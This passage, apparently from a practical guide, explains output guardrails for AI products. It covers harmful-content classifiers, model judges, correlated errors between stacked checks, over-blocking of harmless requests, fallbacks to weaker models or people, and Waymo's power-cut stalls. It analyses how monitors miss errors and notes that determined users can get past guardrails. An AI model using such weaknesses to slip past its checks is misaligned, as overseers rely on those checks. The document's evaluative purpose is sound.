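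Test sets can also make a checker look worse than it is. According to *Retromorphic Testing*, the people who labelled RAGTruth, a widely used test set, missed many unsupported passages. When a checker correctly flags one of these, it counts as a false alarm.

### Classifiers for harmful content

A harmful-content classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, and the product blocks text that scores above a threshold. Developers train the classifier on examples labelled by people or other models, so it can catch insults or instructions for violence that resemble those examples. It misses a wrong dose, because "give 50 mg twice a day" looks equally harmless whether the dose is right or dangerous.

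These classifiers' scores depend heavily on the test. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a classifier catches most harmful texts and most of its flags are correct. The paper's own classifier, LR-Guard, scored 83.7 on the ToxicChat collection when trained on examples from it, but the same version scored 73.8 on another collection, WildGuardMix. OpenAI's Moderation API scored 61.4 on ToxicChat and 12.1 on WildGuardMix. Different definitions of harm may explain part of such a gap. All these tests used people's prompts, so a team that wants to check its model's replies needs its own test. People who deliberately try to get past a guardrail can also make it miss far more than it does in ordinary use.

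### A second language model as judge

A model judge takes the request, the answer and some written criteria, such as "the reply tells the customer to call a vet if the dog has collapsed", and decides whether the answer meets the criteria. It can assess things that are very hard to write rules for, such as whether the answer addresses the question or leaves out an important warning.

A language-model judge is much less reliable than an exact test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on maths problems. If a product can recompute an answer, it should do that instead of using a model to judge it.

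Model judges can also be expensive. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. Each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, so it makes sense to try one before paying for a language model.

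### When most answers are good

Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers and 2% of them are bad. An output check catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones.

| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stops the answer | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Product delivers the answer | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The check reduces the share of bad answers among those delivered from 2% to about 0.2%. But almost three quarters of the answers it stops are good, because good answers outnumbered bad ones 49 to 1 before the check.

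Whether this is worthwhile depends on the same values as the confidence threshold. If a right answer is worth *v*, a wrong one costs *c* and the fallback is worth *u*, then stopping a bad answer gains *u* + *c* and stopping a good one loses *v* − *u*. Leaving aside the cost of running the check, it is worth having if

180(*u* + *c*) > 490(*v* − *u*).

With *v* = 1 and *u* = 0, *c* has to be above about 2.7. A wrong drug dose easily meets that condition, but a bad film recommendation probably doesn't. If the fallback is worth 0.5 instead of 0, *c* only has to be above about 0.9.

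The same check becomes less useful as the model improves. If only 0.2% of answers were bad, it would stop 18 bad answers and 499 good ones, and *c* would have to be above about 28 (with *u* = 0 again). A team that upgrades its model should therefore recalculate whether each output check is still worth having.

Academic conferences that screen papers for made-up references face this problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools for detecting them and calculated that if 2% of references were fake, one flag in 6 to 10 would be correct with the best tools, and fewer than one in 35 with the worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of correct flags among the independent tools, about 16%, but it caught less than half of the fakes.

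When GPT-5.1 could search three databases, it caught 97% of fake references but also flagged 48% of real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and none of the databases is complete. A better design used a rule-based tool first and sent only the uncertain references to a language model. The best version caught 99% of fakes and flagged about 4% of real references. If 2% of references were fake, roughly one flag in three would be correct. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers developed the rule-based tool alongside the test.

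### Adding a second check

A second check helps only if it catches bad answers that the first one misses. If each check misses 10% of bad answers and their errors are independent, both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%, but if they miss exactly the same answers, 10% still get through.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. If the checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of bad answers, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then both miss

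*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two checks each err on 10% of outputs, both err on the same output 1% + 9% × *ρ* of the time, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.3 makes this 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% expected if the errors were independent.

A second check also adds false blocks. Suppose the product in the table adds another check with the same error rates and independent errors. The new check would catch 18 of the 20 bad answers that got past the first one, but would also stop about 466 of the 9,310 good ones. It would stop about 26 good answers for every bad one, compared with fewer than 3 for the first check. So even when the errors are independent, a second check is worthwhile only if bad answers have serious consequences or the new check rarely stops good ones.

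Each further check of the same kind helps less than the last. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains that the errors that survive several checks are the ones those checks are least able to detect, so the next check is less likely to catch them. In one calculation, half of the answers are wrong to begin with, each check catches 70% of errors, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that pass all five would be wrong. With the correlation, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. If this kind of check never catches certain errors, adding more checks will not remove them.

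More checks can even raise the share of wrong answers among those that get through, if the checks keep rejecting good answers while some bad ones pass every time. These results come from theory and simulated data, so they don't show how often this happens in real products. Han's advice to add a check that uses different evidence, rather than another copy of the same one, is still sensible. The pharmacy would probably gain more from recalculating doses than from asking a third model whether the reply looks right.

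### When one model judges another

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This weakens a guardrail that uses one model to judge another's output, because the judge is likely to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself.

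Rao and Callison-Burch found even more overlap. In the cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, which would explain some of the agreement. Sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, so the combination is mainly a way to save money.

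Evidence is mixed on whether the judge should come from a different model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) and found that answers improved most when a model from another family checked them and least when a model checked its own. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by a model from the same family.

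Gorbett and colleagues found very little benefit from pairing models from different families. They trained probes, like those used for confidence scores, to judge whether fixed claims were true. With one type of probe, using different families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse, both accepting 8.9% of false claims compared with 8.4% for pairs from the same family.

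The two studies are compatible. Lu and colleagues had models judge solutions that other models had written, where a model's preference for its own kind of reasoning can matter. Gorbett's study had no written answers, so there was no such preference to avoid. A team should probably avoid having a model check its own answers. Beyond that, the judge's accuracy seems to matter more than which company made it.

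A team can test its own judge with the method in *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies questions about medical images. The researchers collected wrong answers from several models, hid which model had written each one, and had every model judge all of them. Some judges accept many wrong answers regardless of which model wrote them, so the test is whether a judge accepts more of its own wrong answers than its general leniency would predict.

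### Checking the request or the reply

An input guardrail checks only the prompt, not the reply, so it may block "What is suicide?" even though the model would have answered it well, or block a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, November 2026) tested an input check combined with an output check. Jev scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Prompts scoring below 0.3 went straight to a small language model, and the guardrail blocked those scoring 0.9 or more. For scores in between, Jev checked the model's reply without seeing the prompt. The test used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which contained alarming words.

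| Design | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts declined | Replies checked, share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Input check, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Input check plus review of middling scores | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Input check, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Combination with retuned thresholds | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Raising the input check's threshold cut false blocks from 10.8% to 4.0%, the same reduction the second check seems to give, and let fewer harmful prompts through. After all their thresholds were retuned, the two checks together did slightly better on these prompts than the input check alone. When the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, there was no difference, and the best combination they had found didn't review any replies.

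The reply check also made many mistakes. One of the researchers read the 13 replies it blocked and found that six were safe. One harmless question, about staging a massacre for a TV show, passed the input check at the 0.5 threshold, but the combined design blocked the reply. With only 13 blocked replies, the error rate is very uncertain, and a different reply checker might do better. But a team considering a second check should first see what it can achieve by adjusting the threshold of its existing check.

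*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, July 2026) presents OutGuard, a system meant to provide the benefits of an output check without waiting for the complete output. It uses probes to predict whether the reply will be harmful. The important change is that the training labels count a harmful request as safe if the model refuses it, so the probes learn not to flag it.

On the main test with LLaVA, an image-and-text model, OutGuard blocked 7.5% of the cases it should have allowed and missed 5.5% of harmful replies. LoD, an earlier guardrail, blocked 62.5% and missed 0.3%. When Li and Zhan retrained LoD with labels for replies instead of requests, it blocked 11.2% and missed 9.5%. Most of the reduction in false blocks therefore seems to come from the change in labels, which also led to more misses.

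OutGuard did much worse on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, blocking 58% of them with LLaVA and 63% with another model, Qwen. The other guardrails blocked 71% to 100%. These prompts were the same kind as in the November study, with pictures added, so looking at the upcoming reply doesn't ensure a low rate of false blocks.

### Delay and streaming

Chatbots usually *stream* a reply, showing it word by word as the model writes it, which conflicts with checking the output before anyone sees it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 400-token reply takes eight seconds. With streaming, the customer can start reading almost at once, but if a guardrail needs the whole reply, the customer has to wait eight seconds plus the time the check takes.

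A product can compromise by checking one sentence at a time. A sentence of 25 tokens takes half a second to write, so the text appears half a second late, plus the time for each check. This works well enough for catching insults or checking claims against a source, but badly for errors that depend on several sentences, such as a dose in the first sentence that is wrong only for the weight given in the last one. By the time the guardrail stops the reply, the customer may have read the dose. The pharmacy could stream general advice and hold back any reply that contains a dose until it has checked all of it.

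The speed of the check also matters. In Li and Zhan's tests, OutGuard took 0.2 seconds per decision on average, while the other systems took between 0.003 and 3.7 seconds. Islam and colleagues made their classifier about 19 times faster than the model it learned from, with similar accuracy, by training it to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning. A 3.7-second check might be fine for a report that somebody will read tomorrow, but not for every sentence of a chat.

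### Why no general guardrail can be perfect

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves a limit on output guardrails. It treats a policy as a set of forbidden texts. A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can correctly determine, for every text and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it. If a model can produce every finite text, a program can be a perfect guard for it, stopping all the forbidden texts and none of the others, if and only if the policy is decidable.

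An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as a perfect guard. A perfect guard can also be used to decide the policy. Suppose you have one and want to know whether the policy forbids a certain text. You can run the model on every possible prompt and every possible set of random choices, one after another, until it produces that text. The search always ends because the model can produce every text. You then give the text and its prompt to the guard, and its output answers the question. This procedure is an algorithm for deciding the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, a perfect guard can't exist either.

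A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, so a perfect guard for it exists. A ban on exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, and so is a ban on programs that would ever perform a certain harmful action, if the programs are unrestricted. For an undecidable policy, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

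The theorem allows for a guardrail that rarely fails, because infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of what a model writes. Amer and colleagues point out that for any fixed pattern of use, a finite list of texts covers all but, say, a millionth of the outputs. A guardrail that passes the permitted texts on that list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks at most one output in a million. Nobody could write such a list for a real chatbot, but its existence shows that the theorem sets no minimum error rate, so a team still has to measure how often its guardrail fails.

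The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a model whose output length is limited. Such a model can produce only finitely many texts, so a perfect guard exists in principle, though it may be impractical to find or run.

A perfect check is sometimes possible later, when the output leads to an action. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file, but software that monitors a running program can stop it before it deletes one. If the pharmacy's assistant can place orders, the ordering system can block any order for a prescription drug that has no prescription on file, whatever the assistant has told the customer.

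## What the product does instead when a guardrail stops it

When the pharmacy's software blocks a reply or an order, the customer still needs help, so the value of a guardrail depends on what the customer gets instead. In the 1,000-question example, the guardrail withheld 80 wrong answers and 120 right ones. With *v*, *c* and *u* again standing for the value of a right answer, the cost of a wrong one and the value of the fallback, the net gain from the guardrail is

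80(*u* + *c*) − 120(*v* − *u*).

With *v* = 1 and *c* = 1, this is 200*u* − 40. If the fallback is an apology worth 0, the guardrail produces a net loss of 40. If the fallback is a pharmacist's reply worth 0.5, it produces a net gain of 60. The fallback matters less to this decision when errors are serious. With *c* = 9, the gain is 200*u* + 600, so a guardrail that only offers an apology is still much better than no guardrail.

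### Showing nothing, asking again or answering in part

The simplest fallback is to show nothing. This works when the user didn't ask for the output and can easily carry on without it, as with Smart Reply and code completion. In a chat, a missing reply looks like a fault, so the pharmacy should at least say it can't answer and give the customer a phone number.

Asking for a better input works if the input is the problem and the user can fix it. A customer can retake a blurred photo of a prescription, but a sharper photo won't help if the vet's handwriting is illegible. The product should explain what was wrong and limit the number of attempts. If those attempts fail, it needs another fallback, which can be expensive, as when eye-screening programmes send patients to hospital because their images are unreadable.

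A clarifying question, which GOV.UK Chat also uses, works if the user can supply the missing fact, as most owners can with their dog's weight. But if the model doesn't know whether two drugs interact, asking the customer a question won't help.

The product can also give part of an answer, or a link. The pharmacy could explain that the dose depends on the dog's weight and link to the leaflet. The part it gives has to be correct and safe on its own, because some customers will read no further.

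A short list of candidates is another kind of partial answer. *Post-Abstention* (Varshney and Baral, 2023) tested this on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. A small model got 34% of the questions wrong when it gave one answer to each. When it gave its two best answers to every question on which its confidence was below 0.8, neither answer was right on 26%. The list helps only if the user can tell which answer is right. A customer could probably pick the right drug from two names by looking at the box, but couldn't choose safely between two doses.

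### Using a simpler model or trying again

A simpler model can be a useful fallback even if it is worse overall, because it may make different errors. Suppose the pharmacy still has its old prescription software, which reads fixed positions on the forms it was programmed for. It gets 70% of all prescriptions right, compared with 88% for the new model. But many of the 200 prescriptions that the guardrail stops are on those forms, and the old software gets 150 of the 200 right, while the new model would have got 120 right.

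Only the old software's accuracy on the 200 prescriptions the guardrail stops matters. If it struggled with the same faint print as the new model, it might get only 80 of them right, and the pharmacy would do better to remove the guardrail.

Even if the old software reads 150 of the 200 prescriptions correctly, a quarter of its readings are wrong, compared with 5% of the readings the new model is allowed to give. The old software therefore needs an output guardrail too. Suppose a check passes 120 of its readings, 6 of them wrong, and sends the other 80 prescriptions to a pharmacist. The two systems together then handle 920 of the 1,000 prescriptions with 46 errors, so coverage rises from 80% to 92% and selective risk stays at 5%.

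When a guardrail stops the model, the software can follow a hand-written rule instead. For a repeat order, it could use the dose on the previous prescription, as long as something checks that the vet hasn't changed the dose.

The product can also retry the request in another way. Varshney and Baral trained a second model to estimate which of the first model's ten best answers was most likely to be right, then combined the two models' scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the system had declined 3,411 of the SQuAD questions. On the second try, it answered 1,110 of them. It changed the answer to 186 of these, which raised the number right from 87 to 116. For the other 924, it gave the original answer because its confidence score was now high enough.

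With the threshold at 0.48, the second try raised coverage from 69.9% to 80.9% and selective risk from 21.9% to 24.8%. Lowering the threshold to reach the same coverage would have given a risk of 25.8%, so the extra model prevented about one error per 100 answers. Varshney and Baral also tried rewording each question ten times and averaging the results, which made almost no difference on SQuAD but beat the second model on several other datasets. The main model had only 11 million parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, but any team can make the same comparison before adding a second try.

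Passing the request to a stronger model is often the easiest option to set up. If the stronger model costs 20 times as much and receives 20% of the requests, the average cost per request is 1 + 0.2 × 20, or 5 times the cost of using the cheap model alone. Passing requests on helps only if the stronger model is right where the cheap one is wrong, which a team can check on a sample of blocked requests.

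### Passing requests to a weaker model

Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the risk is that the stronger one would give dangerously effective help. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Its classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model.

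When a guardrail wrongly blocked a query to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered it, so the user got a somewhat worse answer instead of none. If a reply from Opus 4.8 was worth 0.9 of a reply from Fable 5, each false block lost the user a tenth of the reply's value instead of all of it, and Anthropic could allow ten times as many false blocks for the same total loss to users. Anthropic used this leeway at launch. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries so that people in other fields wouldn't have to wait for a more precise classifier.

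Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts harmful and harmless requests together, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards stopped harmless ones. It also averages over all users, so a biology student could get a fallback in every session while a novelist never got one.

In a small outside test at launch, published on the site seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which subjects the tester included.

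In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and on professional research that could be misused. If it did, roughly 85% or more of the biology fallbacks at launch were false blocks by Anthropic's later standard. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. A later version, Fable 5.1, also had fewer false blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic expected its safeguards to trigger more often than Opus 5's.

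Rerouting also makes a product harder to evaluate. Anthropic said it would tell users about every fallback, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't easily tell which model they were getting. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the result didn't measure how Fable 5 performs alone. Any product with a fallback should record what produced each answer, or its team won't know whether a change in quality came from the model or from the fallback.

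### Handing the case to a person

People are a good fallback if they do better than the model on the cases they receive and the user can wait. Their usual accuracy is a poor guide to how they will do on these cases, because the guardrail selects difficult ones. A pharmacist who misreads 1% of all prescriptions might misread 10% of the ones the model couldn't read.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested people on photos that a model had deferred to them. The photos came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, and the task was to say whether each one showed an animal. The model deferred about 1% of the photos. It was 58% accurate on those and 98% accurate on the rest. Individual volunteers had been about 96% accurate on photos in general.

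The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred photos. Each person saw 20 photos with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the photos so that the model was right on half of them.

With no message, people were right on 58.4% of the photos. The note alone raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because people looked more carefully once they knew a photo was difficult. The guess made people less accurate, lowering their average from 60.2% on photos shown without one to 57.8% on photos shown with one.

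People also tended to make the same mistakes as the model. When they couldn't see its guess, they were right on 66.3% of the photos it got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, about what they would get by guessing. Weighting these rates by the model's 58% accuracy on all the deferred photos suggests that people would get about 60% of them right. Handing the photos to people would then have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, even though the volunteers' usual accuracy was 96%.

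Compared with showing no message, showing people the model's guess raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. If the model is right on a share *q* of the deferred cases, showing the guess helps when 5.1*q* > 8.7(1 − *q*), which means *q* is above about 63%. A guardrail that works well defers many cases the model gets wrong, so *q* will often be lower than that. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other tasks, so a team should test its own reviewers with and without the guess.

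Telling people that the model declined can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians nine written cases each, based on real patients in hospital with acute breathing failure. The failure had three possible causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient could have any combination of them. The clinicians decided the first three cases alone. For the other six, a model predicted how likely each cause was. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of all the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones.

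The table compares decisions about the causes for which the second group saw no prediction. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A note that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% wasn't statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. They could also see the model's predictions for the other causes, which may have drawn their attention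 away from the withheld one. Jabbour and colleagues point out that for these patients a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unneeded one.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers didn't test whether this difference was significant, and the experienced group included more physicians, but the result is some reason to train reviewers on cases where the model declines.

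Handovers can also be too rare. A pharmacist who reads prescriptions all day will probably notice an odd dose, but one who gets a single difficult prescription every few weeks may be slow and out of practice, and will have to interrupt other work to review it. To keep reviewers in practice, a team can add ordinary prescriptions to their queue, including some with known answers to measure the reviewers' accuracy.

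### When the number of handovers rises

A product that rarely hands cases to people saves them a lot of work. Bondi and colleagues estimated that handing over only 1% of the Serengeti photos would cut the time people spent on them from about 300 hours a month to 3. But a small increase in the handover rate can multiply the reviewers' work.

Suppose a product gets 100,000 requests an hour and hands 1% of them, or 1,000 cases, to reviewers. If the rate rises to 5%, reviewers get 5,000 cases an hour. The drop in coverage from 99% to 95% may look small, but reviewers have five times as much work. If each reviewer handles 20 cases an hour, the product needs 50 reviewers at the lower rate and 250 at the higher one.

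With 60 reviewers, the team can handle 1,200 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by 3,800 an hour. After two hours, 7,600 cases are waiting, and a new case waits more than six hours. When the rate returns to 1%, the reviewers have time for only 200 extra cases an hour, so clearing the backlog takes another 38 hours.

Sudden rises in handovers are common because one cause often affects many requests. If a large chain of vets changes its prescription template, the pharmacy's model may have low confidence on every prescription from the chain that morning. A team should plan for the worst hour instead of the average one, and set an alert on the handover rate. It also needs a fallback for when the queue is full, such as telling customers to phone their vet.

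### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

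According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual level, and replies slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

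Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and was recorded as needing outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, so accounts that give 1,593 as the number of stalled cars are wrong. Waymo says heavy traffic caused some of the stops, so not all of them happened at dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

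The rest caused serious trouble. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road.

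Waymo hasn't disclosed how many remote workers were covering San Francisco that evening. In February 2026 it had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If the number was similar in December, there was one worker for every 12 cars that entered the blackout area, even if none were helping cars in other cities.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. More staff or an earlier suspension would have helped, but the cars' behaviour while they waited also made things worse. Unlike a chatbot user waiting in a queue, a car waiting at a junction can block an ambulance or other robotaxis. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars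 first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that have lost power. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. This is better than hiring enough remote workers for the worst night, because a single power cut led hundreds of cars to send requests. But it also removes a human check at junctions where a car would have been unsure. Whether the change is safe depends on how often the remote workers would have told a car to wait.

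## Choosing between a conditional design and a simpler one

Waymo's remote checks were a sensible precaution, but they caused new problems. Any guardrail can do this, so before building one, a team should find out whether a simpler product would work just as well.

### Simpler designs

The pharmacy could replace the model with a web page that has the drug leaflets, the opening hours and a phone number, which would avoid the risk of a model inventing a dose. If only a few customers a day have questions, a model may never be worth the work of building and checking it. In O'Reilly's *From Product Goal to ML Framing*, another chapter of the 2020 handbook, Ameisen advises teams to decide what the product should achieve before deciding whether it needs machine learning.

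Ameisen would never use machine learning where a team could confidently write a set of fixed rules and easily maintain them. The chapter's example is tax software, because the government has already published the rules and people don't tolerate errors in their tax returns.

A fixed list of answers works when people keep asking for the same things. Jawbone, which made fitness trackers, let users type in what they had eaten. Its team covered 80% of phrases by labelling the 100 most common ones by hand, according to the data scientist Monica Rogati, quoted in *Book Review*, an article about Ameisen's handbook. One person can check 100 entries in an afternoon, and a corrected entry stays right. The other 20% probably contained many different phrases, so each new entry would soon add little coverage.

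Running the model on everything makes sense if errors do little harm or users can reverse them. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the examples of a smart thermostat, which the user can turn back down, and a company that chooses clothes for its customers and pays for returns. This design never withholds a right answer. The team also sees what happens after every request, which makes the model much easier to improve.

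At the other extreme, a person can handle everything. If the pharmacy receives 50 prescriptions a day and each takes two minutes, a pharmacist can read them all in under two hours. A model with guardrails is unlikely to save enough of that time to justify a wrong dose.

Having a person check every answer a model drafts is less safe than it sounds. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave too little weight to the AI's predictions but also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the paper is therefore a conditional design that automates the cases where the AI is confident.

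A narrower feature avoids difficult requests by giving users no way to make them. The pharmacy's assistant could be limited to tracking orders, with buttons instead of a text box. Customers would know what to expect, and the pharmacy wouldn't have to rely on a classifier to detect dosage questions. However, the assistant also couldn't answer the many dosage questions the model would have got right.

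The product can also show doubtful results and mark them as such. *Planning for Mistakes* distinguishes systems that act on a prediction, systems that ask the user to confirm it, and systems that only annotate what the user sees, as a grammar checker does by underlining a word. Users who are asked to confirm too often learn to dismiss the requests. Annotation is less intrusive, and it suits models that are often wrong if users can judge the results well. For example, a pharmacist could work quickly through a list of prescriptions with the uncertain doses highlighted.

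But even people with good judgment can misread this kind of help. Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people don't allow for the overlap between what they know and what the AI knows. If a pharmacist and a model both read a smudged "10" as "100", the pharmacist may take the agreement as confirmation, even though the same smudge caused both errors.

The order of a product's results matters too. A search engine normally puts weak matches at the bottom, where few people see them. *Book Review* points out that this protection disappears when a shopper sorts by price, so the shop should then require a higher score before showing a result.

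### Paying for a better model

The last alternative is to spend the money on a stronger model instead of a guardrail. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put the choice in dollars. The total cost of a request is

*C* + *λ*<sub>L</sub>*L* + *λ*<sub>E</sub>[error] + *λ*<sub>A</sub>[abstention],

where *C* is the computing cost, *L* is the delay, and each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The three *λ*s are the prices of a second's delay, an error and an abstention. A team estimates the prices and picks the design with the lowest average cost.

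They used this to compare a strong model with a *cascade* on hard mathematics problems. In a cascade, a weaker model answers first and passes the question on if its confidence in the answer is low. If delay cost nothing, the strong model alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. The strong model was slow, so putting a price on delay favoured the cascade. At $0.50 a minute, the strong model was better only when an error cost more than $10, and at $10 a minute the threshold rose to $1,000.

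The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as its first model did much better than the others. It beat the strong model in most scenarios, even when an error cost as much as $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate on the problems than a smaller Llama model, but it was better at judging which of its own answers were right. It also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have slightly inflated its results, although it had the correct solutions to grade from. All these models are now old and the cascades were tested on only 250 questions, so the dollar figures matter less than the general pattern. A strong model is usually the simplest way to reduce costly errors, unless the weaker one is unusually good at recognising its own mistakes.

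Teams can easily underestimate the cost of an error. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit, and get $333, which is roughly what the error costs the doctor's insurer. The cost to the patient could be far higher, and a team that leaves it out will choose too weak a model or too loose a threshold.

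### What a guardrail adds

Compared with these alternatives, a guardrail adds some delay to every request, even the ones it lets through. Simple checks add very little. In one of Doku's tests, the confidence check took 0.7 milliseconds on a typical request and under 5 milliseconds on 99% of requests. A language model that judges another model's replies can take seconds.

The upkeep is often a bigger burden. Somebody has to collect labelled examples, retune thresholds, look into complaints and staff the fallback. This work can outweigh a gain in accuracy. The payments company Stripe removed a component of its fraud detector that was improving accuracy, because keeping it held back the team's other work, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*.

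A guardrail also creates new ways for the product to fail. If the checking software crashes, the product either sends out unchecked answers or stops answering. The pharmacy should probably stop giving doses but keep giving opening hours, and it has to decide this before a crash. Reviewers can get more cases than they can handle, as Waymo's did. Even a very accurate guardrail blocks some good requests. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the company's fraud detector wrongly blocks just 0.1% of legitimate payments. But only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so Stripe blocks about one legitimate payment for every fraudulent one attempted.

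### A comparison on 1,000 requests

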